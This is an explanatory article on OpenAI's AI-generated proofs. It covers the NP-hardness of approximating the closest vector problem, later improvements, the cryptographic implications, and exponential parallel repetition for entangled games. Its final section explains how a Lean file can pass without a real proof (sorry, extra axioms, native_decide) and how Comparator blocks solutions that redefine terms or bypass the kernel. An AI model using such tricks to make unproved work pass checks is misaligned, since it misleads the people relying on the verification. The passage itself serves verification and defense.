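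The difference between the target and any lattice point, reduced modulo 2, solves the equations. Each odd entry in the difference adds at least 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distance is at least the number of 1s in the solution with the fewest. Subtracting that solution from the target gives a lattice point at exactly that squared distance. If the minimum number of 1s differs by a factor of G between two cases, the distance from the target to the nearest lattice point therefore differs by a factor of √G.

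### Writing a truth assignment as tables

The equations describe a polynomial. Suppose the formula has m variables, each with a different number called its anchor. For any choice of true (1) or false (0) for each variable, exactly one polynomial Q of degree below m takes the chosen values at the anchors. For example, if three variables have anchors 1, 2 and 3 and values 1, 0 and 1, then Q(X) = (X − 2)².

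The reduction records Q in a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for every number p that is not an anchor and a column for every possible value w. Row p has a single 1, in column Q(p). In the example, Q(4) = 4, Q(5) = 9 and Q(6) = 16, so row 4 has its 1 in column 4, row 5 in column 9 and row 6 in column 16. The example uses ordinary numbers for simplicity. The actual construction uses a finite field of q elements in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the table has q columns and nearly q rows.

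Besides this global table, each clause (one of the formula's three-part conditions) has its own table for each way of satisfying it. A clause with three different variables can be satisfied in seven ways. If the assignment satisfies the clause, the table for the way it does so is a copy of the global table, and the clause's other tables contain only 0s.

The equations require four things:

- Every row of the global table has an odd number of 1s.
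- The tables belonging to any one clause add up to the global table, position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0.
- For each j up to a limit T, add up wʲ over the columns w in which a row has a 1. As the row p varies, these power sums must be the values of a polynomial in p of degree at most mj.
- If a clause table stands for an assignment that gives a variable the value β, the same kind of condition holds for the sums of ((w − β)/(p − a))ʲ, where a is the variable's anchor. The polynomial's degree must now be at most (m − 1)j.

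These conditions are all linear, because the unknowns are the 0s and 1s and the powers are known coefficients. The condition that a list of values comes from a low-degree polynomial is also linear. For example, three values u, v and w at equally spaced points lie on a straight line exactly when u − 2v + w = 0.

A satisfying assignment meets all four conditions. Each row used has a single 1, at Q(p), so the j-th power sum is Q(p)ʲ, whose degree is less than mj. The last condition holds because Q(X) − β is divisible by X − a exactly when Q(a) = β. In the example, the variable with anchor 3 has the value 1, and

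((X − 2)² − 1)/(X − 3) = X − 1,

which is again a polynomial. A table standing for the value 0 would need (X − 2)²/(X − 3) to be one, and it is not.

With ℓ clauses, a satisfying assignment puts one 1 in each row of ℓ + 1 tables and nothing in the other tables. This arrangement gives the nearby lattice point. The total number of 1s, called R in the manuscript, is ℓ + 1 times the number of rows per table.

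### Why an unsatisfiable formula forces many 1s

A linear equation cannot require a row to contain exactly one 1. The system for an unsatisfiable formula may therefore still have solutions in which a row contains many 1s. OpenAI's proof shows that any solution with too few 1s would yield a satisfying assignment, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, every solution must contain many 1s.

Let N be the sum of 100, the formula's length, its number of variables and its number of clauses. If a solution has at most about N² times as many 1s as R, then in every table nearly all rows have at most N⁴ 1s. The proof sets the other rows aside. Each remaining row gives an unordered set of at most N⁴ values, but nothing yet connects the values in one row with those in the next.

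The power sums supply the connection. Suppose that row p contains the two values √p and −√p. Starting with j = 0, their power sums are 2, 0, 2p, 0, 2p² and so on, all of them polynomials in p, although neither value is a polynomial in p. The two values are the roots of some equation Y² + cY + d = 0. Multiplying this equation by 1 or by Y and adding over the two roots gives

2p + 0·c + 2d = 0 and 0 + 2p·c + 0·d = 0,

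so c = 0 and d = −p. The single equation Y² = X therefore describes all the rows at once.

The general argument does the same for up to N⁴ values in a row. Since the power sums are polynomials in p, solving one linear system with p replaced by an indeterminate X gives one equation for each table. The roots of each equation are functions of X, which can be polynomials such as Q or more general algebraic functions such as √X. Each row of the global table has an odd number of 1s, so the table has an odd number of these functions, and therefore at least one.

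The divided sums then determine the value of each function at the anchors. Take a function f from a clause table that stands for the value β at anchor a. If f did not have the value β there, (f − β)/(X − a) would become infinite at a. The sums of its powers over all functions in the table are polynomials, which never become infinite. Infinities from different functions could cancel in some of the sums. But the infinities in the individual terms grow with the power j, while the amount of cancellation that a long run of consecutive powers allows is bounded, so with enough powers the assumption leads to a contradiction. (A function like √X has two possible values at most points, and the proof fixes one choice at each anchor.)

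Every function in the global table also occurs in at least one table of each clause. A clause's tables add up to the global table, so their power sums add up to those of the global table. If some functions occurred an odd number of times among the clause's tables and the global table together, the power sums of those functions would all be zero from j = 0 to T, which is impossible for a nonempty set of distinct functions of this size.

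We now choose one function from the global table. For each clause, this function occurs in a table that represents a way of satisfying that clause, and its values at the anchors are the ones specified by that table. Since the function has only one value at each anchor, the values used to satisfy different clauses agree on every shared variable, so the values at the anchors satisfy the whole formula.

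### What replaces the older machinery

An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates only one clause out of millions, so a naive translation would give a tiny difference in distance between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Earlier proofs of strong hardness began with the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which shows how to rewrite any formula so that, if it is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. Dinur and colleagues then enlarged this difference with further constructions.

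In OpenAI's reduction, changing a single variable changes nearly every row of the table, because two different polynomials of degree below m agree at fewer than m points. The table is an expanded form of a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code from 1960 that encodes a message as the values of a polynomial.

Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, discussed the proof on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, in the episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). He called the step from formulas to codes "really original, really elegant" and said that neither he nor the coding and complexity specialists he asked had seen anything like it. Shortly before the release, he would have guessed that approximating CVP to within even a small fixed power of n was probably not NP-hard. Peikert is well placed to judge the novelty because he and Huck Bennett combined Reed–Solomon codes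 with a similar lattice construction in 2023, though for a different lattice problem and with a randomized reduction.

OpenAI acknowledges that several ingredients are older. Recovering a set from its power sums follows a method that Massey published in 1969. Ar, Lipton, Rubinfeld and Sudan studied in 1998 how to reconstruct algebraic functions from unordered lists of their values. Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Ren also avoided the PCP theorem in 2025, but only for constant factors in the corresponding problem on codes. The new step makes the power sums of all the values in a row behave like polynomials, and uses this to recover one assignment that satisfies every clause.

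### Where the exponent 1/400 comes from

The proof needs enough power sums and enough rows for these arguments to work. OpenAI chose

- at most N⁴ ones in a row that the proof keeps,
- T = N³⁰ power sums,
- a field of about N²⁰⁰ elements.

The dimension n of the lattice equals the number of unknowns, which is the number of tables times rows times columns, at most 40N⁴⁰¹. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the number of 1s increases by a factor of about N², or more precisely n^(1/200). Distances increase by the square root of that factor, n^(1/400).

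For n = 1,000,000, this factor is only about 1.035, while √n is 1,000. A factor of 2 requires n = 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Except for trivial formulas, which it treats separately, the reduction never produces a lattice with as few as a million dimensions. Because N is always above 100, the smallest lattice it produces for any other formula has more than 10⁸⁰⁵ dimensions, where the factor is above 100.

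The 2003 factor is larger than the new one until n is enormous. With a = 1 and logarithms to base 2, n^(1/log log n) is about 25 at n = 1,000,000, and it falls below n^(1/400) only when n exceeds 2 to the power 2⁴⁰⁰. The new theorem is stronger asymptotically because its exponent stays fixed, but theorems of this kind give little information about any particular dimension.

### Codes and other ways of measuring distance

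The codewords of a binary linear code are the solutions of a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all 0. Finding the codeword nearest to a received string is equivalent to finding the solution with the fewest 1s to a system like OpenAI's intermediate one. The theorem therefore also shows that approximating the distance to the nearest codeword within a factor of n^(1/200) is NP-hard, where n is the length of the code.

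Previously, this problem was known to be NP-hard to approximate only within constant factors. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) notes that hardness within nearly polynomial factors needed the further assumption that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms. Both the old and new results concern algorithms that must work for every linear code and every received string, so they do not conflict with the fast decoders engineers use, which exploit the structure of particular codes and handle a limited number of errors.

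The lattice result also holds for other measures of length. The ℓₚ norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values, so p = 2 gives ordinary distance. In the standard construction, the p-th power of the distance equals the number of 1s in the lightest solution. CVP is therefore NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/(200p)) for every fixed rational p ≥ 1. Peikert's *Limits on the Hardness of Lattice Problems in ℓₚ Norms* (2008) proved a close analogue of the Euclidean result for every p above 2, so the apparent limit near √n applies to those norms too.

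### From 1/400 to almost 1/2

The number 400 has no special significance. Peikert told Security Cryptography Whatever that he asked a model to improve the exponent and got about 1/28 by changing only the numbers in the proof. The manuscript's inequalities allow this. If the proof keeps rows with up to Nᵏ 1s instead of N⁴, it needs about N^(5k+1) power sums and a field of about N^(7k+2) elements, which gives a lattice of dimension about N^(14k+5). The number of 1s grows by a factor of about N^(k−1). As k grows, the exponent for codes, (k − 1)/(14k + 5), approaches 1/14, and the exponent for lattices approaches 1/28.

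*Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), posted on 12 August, keeps OpenAI's equations but makes the tables much smaller by improving the estimates in two steps of the analysis. OpenAI extends the description of a table from one power sum to the next, adding a denominator each time, whereas the preprint handles all the power sums together with a single denominator. It also groups together all functions that become infinite equally fast at an anchor, so it needs fewer powers to rule them out.

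| Analysis | Power sums | Field size | Dimension | Limiting exponent, codes | Limiting exponent, lattices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates, with k free | N^(5k+1) | N^(7k+2) | N^(14k+5) | 1/14 | 1/28 |
| August preprint | N^(2k+1) | N^(2k+2) | N^(4k+5) | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The same month, Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, showed hardness of approximation for every exponent below 1/2 for lattices and below 1 for codes. Peikert credited the lattice result to someone posting on Twitter as "Mira", but the podcast's notes link to Song's paper.

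Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains the method. It starts by writing the formula as quadratic equations. A clause "x or y or z" is false exactly when (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = 1, so the clause holds if a new variable u satisfies

u = (1 − x)(1 − y) and u(1 − z) = 0.

Each product of two variables then becomes a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear. A satisfying assignment corresponds to a table of products with rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Linear equations can't enforce this property, so the proof again recovers an assignment from any solution with few 1s, using recurrences between power sums.

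The main gain comes from the shape of the construction. OpenAI's tables have about as many rows as columns, and the number of rows must be much larger than the number of 1s per row that the proof allows. Song's code has at most q sample points, with (v + 1)²qʳ positions for each, where v is the number of variables in the quadratic equations. A large enough r makes the number of sample points negligible compared with the number of positions at each, so almost the whole length of the code contributes to the gap.

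Gao's newer reduction also produces a much smaller lattice. For an exponent of 0.4, the lattice has dimension of order v¹⁴⁵ divided by a power of log v, while OpenAI's lattice grows like N⁴⁰¹ for an exponent of 0.0025. Gao's reduction also gets a much larger factor, but neither reduction is practical.

OpenAI's manuscript left open how large an exponent below 1/2 was possible. Song's theorem answers this, since NP-hardness within C√n would imply NP = coNP. According to Gao, that limit applies for every C above about 0.368. Hardness for fixed exponents below 1/2 does not cover factors just below the limit, such as √n/log n, which remain open.

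For codes, the hardness results now nearly match what known algorithms achieve. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* cites a polynomial-time algorithm by Alon, Panigrahy and Yekhanin that approximates the distance to the nearest codeword within order n/log n. So unless P = NP, the best factor achievable in polynomial time lies between n^(1−ε) and order n/log n. For lattices, there is a wide range of factors above √n for which approximating CVP is probably not NP-hard, but no fast algorithm is known.

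### The shortest vector problem

A related problem is to find a shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, with no target point. For Euclidean distance, proofs that this is hard long depended on randomised reductions. Hair and Sahai (2026) adapted OpenAI's tables to this problem in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓₚ Norm with p > 2*. They used a deterministic reduction to prove that approximating the shortest vector within a factor of n^ε is NP-hard in the ℓₚ norm, for every fixed p > 2 and every positive ε below both (p − 2)/(4p) and 1/8.

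Hair and Sahai had to change two parts of OpenAI's construction. The lattice built from equations modulo 2 always contains vectors with a single entry 2 and zeros elsewhere, which are too short, so they work modulo a large prime. The equations also no longer force any row to contain a nonzero entry. Hair and Sahai instead prove that, for an unsatisfiable formula, a nonzero solution has many nonzero entries either in total or in every nonzero row. They then multiply each row by a matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. For p > 2, this makes a row with many nonzero entries much longer than a row with a single 1.

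They suggested combining OpenAI's power sums with this matrix technique from their own earlier work. OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found a first proof within a few hours.

The result for ordinary (Euclidean) distance is weaker. *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026) proves NP-hardness only for constant factors, and there is still no deterministic proof for a factor that is a fixed power of n.

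### What this means for cryptography

OpenAI's announcement describes CVP as "a foundational lattice question related to post-quantum cryptography". Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published lattice-based standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. OpenAI's theorem is only loosely connected to this cryptography, because NP-hardness differs from cryptographic security in two respects.

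One reason the theorem doesn't show that cryptosystems are secure is that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. A cryptosystem generates its keys at random, so breaking it must be hard for random instances. OpenAI's hard instances are lattices specially constructed from formulas, and the theorem leaves open whether the problem is also hard for random lattices.

The other is the size of the factor. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that breaking certain random instances would let someone approximate lattice problems in the worst case, and Regev and others built encryption on results of this type. But Peikert told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that the factors involved are around n, n^1.5 or n². NP-hardness for factors above √n would imply NP = coNP, so no improvement of OpenAI's exponent is likely to reach them.

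| Factor | Value at n = 1,000,000 | What is known about CVP |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/400) | 1.035 | NP-hard (OpenAI) |
| n^0.4 | 251 | NP-hard (Song) |
| 0.37√n | 370 | NP-hard only if NP = coNP |
| n to n² | 10⁶ to 10¹² | No fast algorithm known; cryptography relies on related problems in this range |
| 2^(n/2) | about 10^150,515 | Babai's algorithm achieves it in polynomial time |

The theorem does not threaten these systems, because it shows that a problem is hard and gives no method of attack. A fast algorithm would threaten them if it achieved much smaller approximation factors than today's fast algorithms do. In 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector to within a factor of about n^4.5. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that the algorithm would not quite break the main lattice-based systems but would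 leave them vulnerable to a further polynomial improvement. Chen's proof turned out to contain an error.

NP-hardness also implies little about running time when the reduction enlarges its input so much. Suppose that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in N. OpenAI's reduction turns a formula of size N into a lattice of dimension n, where n is about N⁴⁰¹, so it would show only that CVP takes time exponential in n^(1/401), which is 1.035 for n = 1,000,000. Cryptographers need attacks to take time exponential in something close to n. *Mind the Gap?* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues) proves a lower bound of that strength for CVP under a standard assumption about 3SAT, but only for some constant approximation factor slightly above 1.

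Peikert said the CVP result is purely about complexity theory, with cryptography "not in this regime at all". But he thought NP-hardness up to nearly √n gives a little more confidence that problems with factors around n are hard, because the two ranges are now close together and the best algorithms are far from both. He added that this is an impression, not a formal argument.

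## Repeated games with entangled players

Chapter 6 of OpenAI's manuscript is about requiring two players to win many copies of a game at once. This is a standard way to enlarge the small differences that proofs of strong hardness usually start from.

### Games and their values

The referee draws a pair of questions (x, y) from a known distribution and sends x to Alice and y to Bob, who cannot communicate. Alice answers a, Bob answers b, and a fixed rule determines from x, y, a and b whether they win. The classical value of the game, ω, is the highest winning probability for players who can agree on a strategy and share random numbers beforehand. The entangled value, ω*, is the supremum of the winning probability for players who can also share a quantum state and each make a measurement that depends on the question received.

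In the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, the questions are two independent random bits. The players must answer with different bits if both questions are 1, and with the same bit otherwise. If both always answer 0, they win three times out of four. No fixed choice of answers does better. To win on the other three question pairs, both players must always give the same bit, so they lose when both questions are 1. Shared random numbers only let the players choose among fixed strategies at random, so ω = 3/4.

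Entangled players can do better. Suppose they share two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where |00⟩ means that both qubits are 0. If they measure along directions that differ by an angle θ, their results agree with probability cos²θ. Alice measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. Their directions differ by 67.5° if both questions are 1 and by 22.5° otherwise, so they win with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854, on every question pair. Boris Tsirelson proved that no shared state gives a higher probability of winning.

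### Why repetition is not simple multiplication

In the n-fold repetition of a game, the referee draws n question pairs independently and sends each player all n questions at once. The players win only if they win every round. If they play each round separately, they win with probability ωⁿ, but their answer in one round can depend on their questions in the others.

In two rounds of CHSH, players who treat the rounds separately win both with probability (3/4)², or 9/16. They can improve on this by answering 0 in both rounds, with two exceptions. If both of Alice's questions are 1, she answers 1 in the first round and 0 in the second. If both of Bob's are 1, he answers 0 in the first and 1 in the second. They then win both rounds for 10 of the 16 possible combinations of questions.

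Sometimes adding a second round does not lower the players' chance of winning. In a game devised by Uriel Feige, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, and they must both name the same player and that player's bit. The classical value is 1/2. In two rounds, both name Alice in the first and Bob in the second, with Alice always stating her own first bit and Bob his own second bit. They win both rounds whenever these two bits are equal, which again has probability 1/2. Feige's game is therefore a counterexample to the conjecture of Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson that the value of n rounds is always ωⁿ. Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao recall this conjecture in *A parallel repetition theorem for entangled two-player one-round games under product distributions* (2013).

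The remaining question was whether the value at least falls exponentially whenever one round has a value below 1.

### What repetition is used for

Complexity theorists use repeated games to prove that problems are hard to approximate. Given a 3SAT formula, the referee sends Alice a random condition and Bob one of its three variables. Alice must give values for all three variables that satisfy the condition, and Bob's value must agree with hers. If the formula is satisfiable, the players can always win. The PCP theorem lets one arrange that, if the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fraction f of the conditions. Bob's answers define an assignment, so with probability at least f Alice receives a condition that it violates. To satisfy that condition, she must disagree with Bob's assignment on at least one of the three variables, and the referee asks Bob about that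 variable with probability 1/3. The classical value is therefore at most 1 − f/3.

Repetition leaves a value of 1 unchanged and pushes a smaller value towards 0. The speed of this decline matters because the number of possible lists of questions grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round multiplied the value by 0.99, about 690 rounds would bring it below 1/1,000. If the value fell like 1/n^(1/4) after n rounds, reaching 1/1,000 would take 10¹² rounds.

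### Results before August 2026

Ran Raz proved exponential decay for all classical two-player games in 1995. Thomas Holenstein later gave a simpler proof with a better rate. For a game with value 1 − ε, Holenstein's bound is

exp(−cε³n/(1 + ℓ)), with ℓ = ln(|A||B|),

where c is a positive constant, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers for Alice and Bob.

The quantum version was an open problem by 2004. Researchers then proved it for one class of games after another:

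- In XOR games, each player answers with one bit, and only whether the two bits agree matters. In 2006 Cleve, Slofstra, Unger and Upadhyay proved that n rounds have a value of exactly (ω*)ⁿ. Entangled players therefore gain nothing from combining rounds of CHSH, although classical players do.
- In unique games, each answer of one player has exactly one winning answer of the other. Kempe, Regev and Toner proved exponential decay in 2008.
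- In projection games, Alice's answer determines Bob's, but not necessarily the reverse. Dinur, Steurer and Vidick (2013), in *A parallel repetition theorem for entangled projection games*, proved exponential decay for these.
- In free games, the two players' questions are independent. Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao proved exponential decay, and Chailloux and Scarpa improved the rate in *Parallel Repetition of Free Entangled Games* (2014).

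For games outside these classes, one could change the game. *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games* (Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen, 2015) replaces each player's question with a blank, independently with probability α, and lets the players win automatically if either receives a blank. This changes the game's value from v to 1 − (1 − α)²(1 − v). With α = 1/2, the entangled value of CHSH rises from 0.854 to 0.963. If the original game's entangled value is below 1, the new game's is too, and the value of the repeated new game falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

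In *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* (2016), Yuen proved the first result that covers all games without modifying them. He showed that the value of a repeated game always tends to zero, but his proof gives only polynomial decay, and he called proving exponential decay "an important open problem". Anchored games can already enlarge gaps in complexity theory, so the open problem was mainly of interest for understanding the games themselves. Yuen, who spent a couple of years on such theorems as a graduate student, wrote in August that the problem was not "anywhere close to" the most important in quantum information theory.

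### The theorem of Chapter 6

OpenAI proved that for every finite two-player game with entangled value 1 − ε < 1, the entangled value of n rounds is at most

exp(−cε¹³n/(ε + ℓ)), with ℓ as before,

where c is the same positive constant for all games. The rate depends on the gap ε and the number of possible answers. It does not depend on the number of questions, their distribution or the size of the shared quantum state.

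The bound falls extremely slowly. The chapter's formula makes c less than 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵, so for CHSH the bound falls below 1/2 only after more than 4 × 10³⁵ rounds. The true value, 0.854ⁿ, is below 1/2 after five rounds. For a fixed number of possible answers, halving a small gap multiplies the number of rounds the bound requires by about 2¹³, or 8,192. OpenAI does not claim that 13 is the best possible exponent.

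### From many rounds to one

The proof assumes that some strategy wins all n rounds with probability above the bound. From this strategy it constructs one that wins a single round with probability greater than 1 − ε, which is impossible.

The proof first selects a small set D of rounds such that players who have won all of D win an average remaining round with probability at least 1 − ε/4. D starts empty. As long as players who have won all of D lose an average remaining round with probability above ε/4, the proof adds a round that they lose with at least that average probability. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning all of D by less than 1 − ε/4. This probability is never below the probability of winning all n rounds, so the procedure ends before D contains half of the rounds.

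One review of the chapter reported an error in this step, but the reviewers withdrew the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that the software used to extract the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of losing a round into the probability of winning it.

Players who face a single game can now treat it as one of the remaining rounds and try to behave as if they had already won D. But three obstacles stand in their way:

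- Winning D makes some questions in the chosen round more likely than they are in the real game.
- The players need a common record of the other rounds, including their answers in D, and nobody supplies one.
- The quantum state after a win in D depends on both players' questions in the chosen round, and each player knows only one of them.

Holenstein's methods for classical games handle the questions and the record. The record contains both players' questions in D and at least one player's question in every other round except the chosen one. Alice's unrecorded questions are independent of Bob's given the record, before conditioning on the win in D. Each player generates a record from the question they receive, using shared random numbers so that the two records agree with high probability.

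The accuracy of all this depends on

η = (ln(1/p) + |D|ℓ)/m,

where p is the probability of winning D, |D| is the number of rounds in D, and m is the number of remaining rounds. The term ln(1/p) measures how far a win in D changes the distribution of everything else, and |D|ℓ limits the information in the recorded answers. Dividing by m gives the share of an average remaining round.

### Aligning the quantum states

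Alice does not know Bob's question, so she describes the shared state by averaging over the questions he might have. Bob likewise averages over her possible questions. If their descriptions are close, quantum correlated sampling, a procedure of Dinur and colleagues, lets them turn a fixed entangled state into approximately the state they need without communicating.

This plan comes from Yuen's 2016 paper. The hard part is showing that the descriptions are close even when winning D is very unlikely. Conditioning on an event of probability p can magnify errors by a factor of 1/p. An estimate with this factor is useful only while p is at least roughly some power of 1/n, so it can prove polynomial but not exponential decay.

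OpenAI's proof removes the factor by revealing Bob's questions one at a time. In quantum theory, a matrix called an effect gives the probability of a measurement result. Alice predicts Bob's answers in D by averaging his effect over the questions she does not know, and this average changes with each question revealed. The difference between the true state and Alice's description comes only from the step that reveals Bob's question in the chosen round. Since the order is random, that step is equally likely to be any of the N steps, so its expected squared change is 1/N of the total for all steps.

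To bound the total, the proof must translate effects into states. For each effect F it needs a map Γ(F) with Γ(F)†Γ(F) = F, where † denotes the adjoint. The obvious choice is the square root of F. OpenAI's proof uses

F(F + u)⁻¹, for all u > 0,

which comes from a standard object called the resolvent. If F is just a number σ, this is the function σ/(σ + u), and the area under its square is σ, as required.

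The proof combines this choice with an entropy function, H(v) = −v ln v. If F is random with average F̄, the average squared distance between Γ(F) and Γ(F̄) is at most H(F̄) minus the average of H(F). For example, if F is 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average squared distance is 0.036 and the drop in H is 0.052. The square root obeys the same inequality for single numbers. OpenAI proved the inequality for the resolvent when F is a matrix, where the order of multiplication matters.

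When the proof adds up the steps, the intermediate values of H cancel, leaving only the first and last. For an event of probability p, the total is at most p ln(1/p). Conditioning on the event still divides by p, but the result is only ln(1/p). If p is 10⁻³⁰, then ln(1/p) is about 69, whereas 1/p is 10³⁰. After including the recorded answers, OpenAI showed that the average squared distance between the true state and each player's description is at most 8η.

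The exponent 13 comes from the last stage. Quantum correlated sampling turns a squared distance of order η into an error of order η^(1/12) in the winning probability. To keep this error below ε, η must be of order ε¹². The number of rounds in D contributes another factor of ε.

### Yuen's assessment

The day after the release, Yuen was pleased that the proof began where the 2016 paper had stopped and went beyond the limits of that paper's strategy. A month earlier, Yuen had made little progress on the problem with GPT-5.5. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean certificate, but did not yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach. OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning goes from the problem statement to the resolvent by "a leap of intuition". Yuen asked whether some broader theory would make the resolvent an obvious choice and what else the technique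 could prove.

Yuen also criticised the write-up for explaining routine steps at length and burying the central one in Section 4, "as if this were the obvious thing to do". The chapter largely supports this criticism. Its introduction announces a new estimate but does not mention the resolvent, which the chapter defines on its 18th page. Section 4 does begin with a clear account of the step-by-step revelation and of what the resolvent achieves. It also cites a 2007 paper by Dénes Petz and a 2014 paper by Kim for related entropy estimates, so the calculation has precedents in matrix analysis. But it does not explain what would lead someone to connect those estimates with repeated games.

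### Better rates and other proofs

Within two weeks of the announcement, Song (2026) reduced the exponent from 13 to 3 in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*. Song kept OpenAI's estimate for the states and improved the final stage in two ways.

The older sampling procedure sorts the coefficients of a quantum state into bins with sharp boundaries, so two nearly equal coefficients can land in different bins. Song used overlapping bins, which reduces the error from order η^(1/12) to order η^(1/4). This alone would give an exponent of 5. The other improvement uses the fact that players with the ideal state almost always win. If they lose with probability α using that state, and instead prepare one whose squared overlap with it is 1 − f, their probability of losing rises by at most a constant times √(αf) + f. A general estimate would give √f, which is much larger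 when α and f are small.

The exponent 3 matches Holenstein's for classical players. It cannot fall below 2 in general, because Kempe and Regev (2009), in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*, found games whose value declines too slowly under repetition for a smaller exponent. Whether 3 is the best possible exponent is still open.

In October, Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, reached the cubic rate with a different proof of the estimate for the states, combined with Song's sampling procedure. Jain compares the new measure of information with those in earlier proofs, which supplies some of the context that Yuen had asked for. One example uses the state

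(|00⟩ + (−1)^(xy)|11⟩)/√2,

whose sign changes only if both questions are 1. Each player's half looks the same for all questions, so the measure that works for classical games does not detect any dependence on the other player's question. Yet players who could prepare this state without communicating would always win CHSH, by measuring both qubits in a suitable direction, and Tsirelson's limit of 0.854 rules this out. The measure in the 2013 proof for free games detects the changing sign, but it also counts any correlation that the questions already had. Jain's measure detects the sign and ignores the existing correlation.

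Anthropic has published another proof, the undated *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, which relies on the theorem about anchored games. It uses a strategy for many rounds of the original game to play fewer rounds of the anchored game, replacing blanks with random questions. The winning probability is a polynomial in a parameter that measures how much of the correlation between the players' questions survives. The anchored theorem bounds this polynomial when the parameter is between 0 and 3/5, and a result from complex analysis extends the bound to the parameter value 1, which corresponds to the original game. The open problem could therefore be solved starting from the earlier theorem on anchored games, without the resolvent, but this proof gives no explicit rate.

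| Result | Upper bound on the entangled value of n rounds |
|---|---|
| Yuen, 2016 | Order s log n/(ε¹⁷n^(1/4)), where s is the length of the answers in bits |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | exp(−cε¹³n/(ε + ℓ)) |
| Song, August 2026 | exp(−cε³n/(ε + ℓ)) |
| Jain, October 2026 | exp(−cε³n/L), where L is the larger of 1 and log₂(\|A\|\|B\|) |
| *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, undated | Ce^(−cn), where C and c depend on the game |

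The constant c differs from row to row.

Jain also bounds the probability of winning more than the expected share of rounds. For 0 < δ ≤ ε, the probability of winning at least a fraction 1 − ε + δ of the rounds is at most exp(−cδ⁵n/(ε²L)). OpenAI had proved a weaker bound, without the factor of ε² in the denominator, in a separate manuscript.

All these theorems are for two players, and the question is difficult for three or more even without entanglement. Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2025) proved that the value falls at least as fast as 1/(log log … log n), with a fixed number of logarithms, for a broad class of such games. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026) has since proved that the value decays exponentially for classical XOR games with any number of players.

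## Checking the proofs, and what they show about the model

A Lean certificate is good evidence that an argument holds, as long as someone has also read the formal statement it proves. It doesn't show who first had the ideas, how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether another model could have done as well.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel accepts the object only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Lean surely contains some bugs, but it should be extremely rare for Lean to accept an invalid proof.

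A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. The word "sorry" makes Lean accept a statement without proof, which leaves everything that relies on it unproved too. An author can also assume a statement by declaring it as an axiom. The command "#print axioms" reveals both by listing what a theorem assumes.

Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows related objects to be treated as equal, and one allows a choice of an element from any non-empty collection. A theorem that depends on any other axiom needs further scrutiny. For instance, the command "native_decide" lets a compiled program do part of the checking and adds an axiom, so the reader must trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel.

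### What the repository contains

OpenAI put its certificates in the GitHub repository openai/ten-proofs. noze examined it on release day and found no "sorry", no added axioms and no "native_decide" in the ten main files. The file formalization.yaml lists each of the twelve main results with the name of its Lean theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Readers can follow the README to build the whole collection, which makes Lean recheck every proof on their own computer.

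The word "sorry" does occur in a folder called ComparatorChallenges, where it is deliberate. Comparator is a checking program from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. It takes a challenge file, which states the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and a solution file, which contains the full proof. The user also writes a short configuration file that names the theorems and the permitted axioms.

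*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) explains how Comparator blocks cheating. A solution might prove a theorem that only resembles the target, or redefine a term so that the target becomes trivial. Comparator therefore requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical in both files. A solution might also bypass the kernel while it compiles, so Comparator compiles it in isolation and then runs the entire proof through the kernel again.

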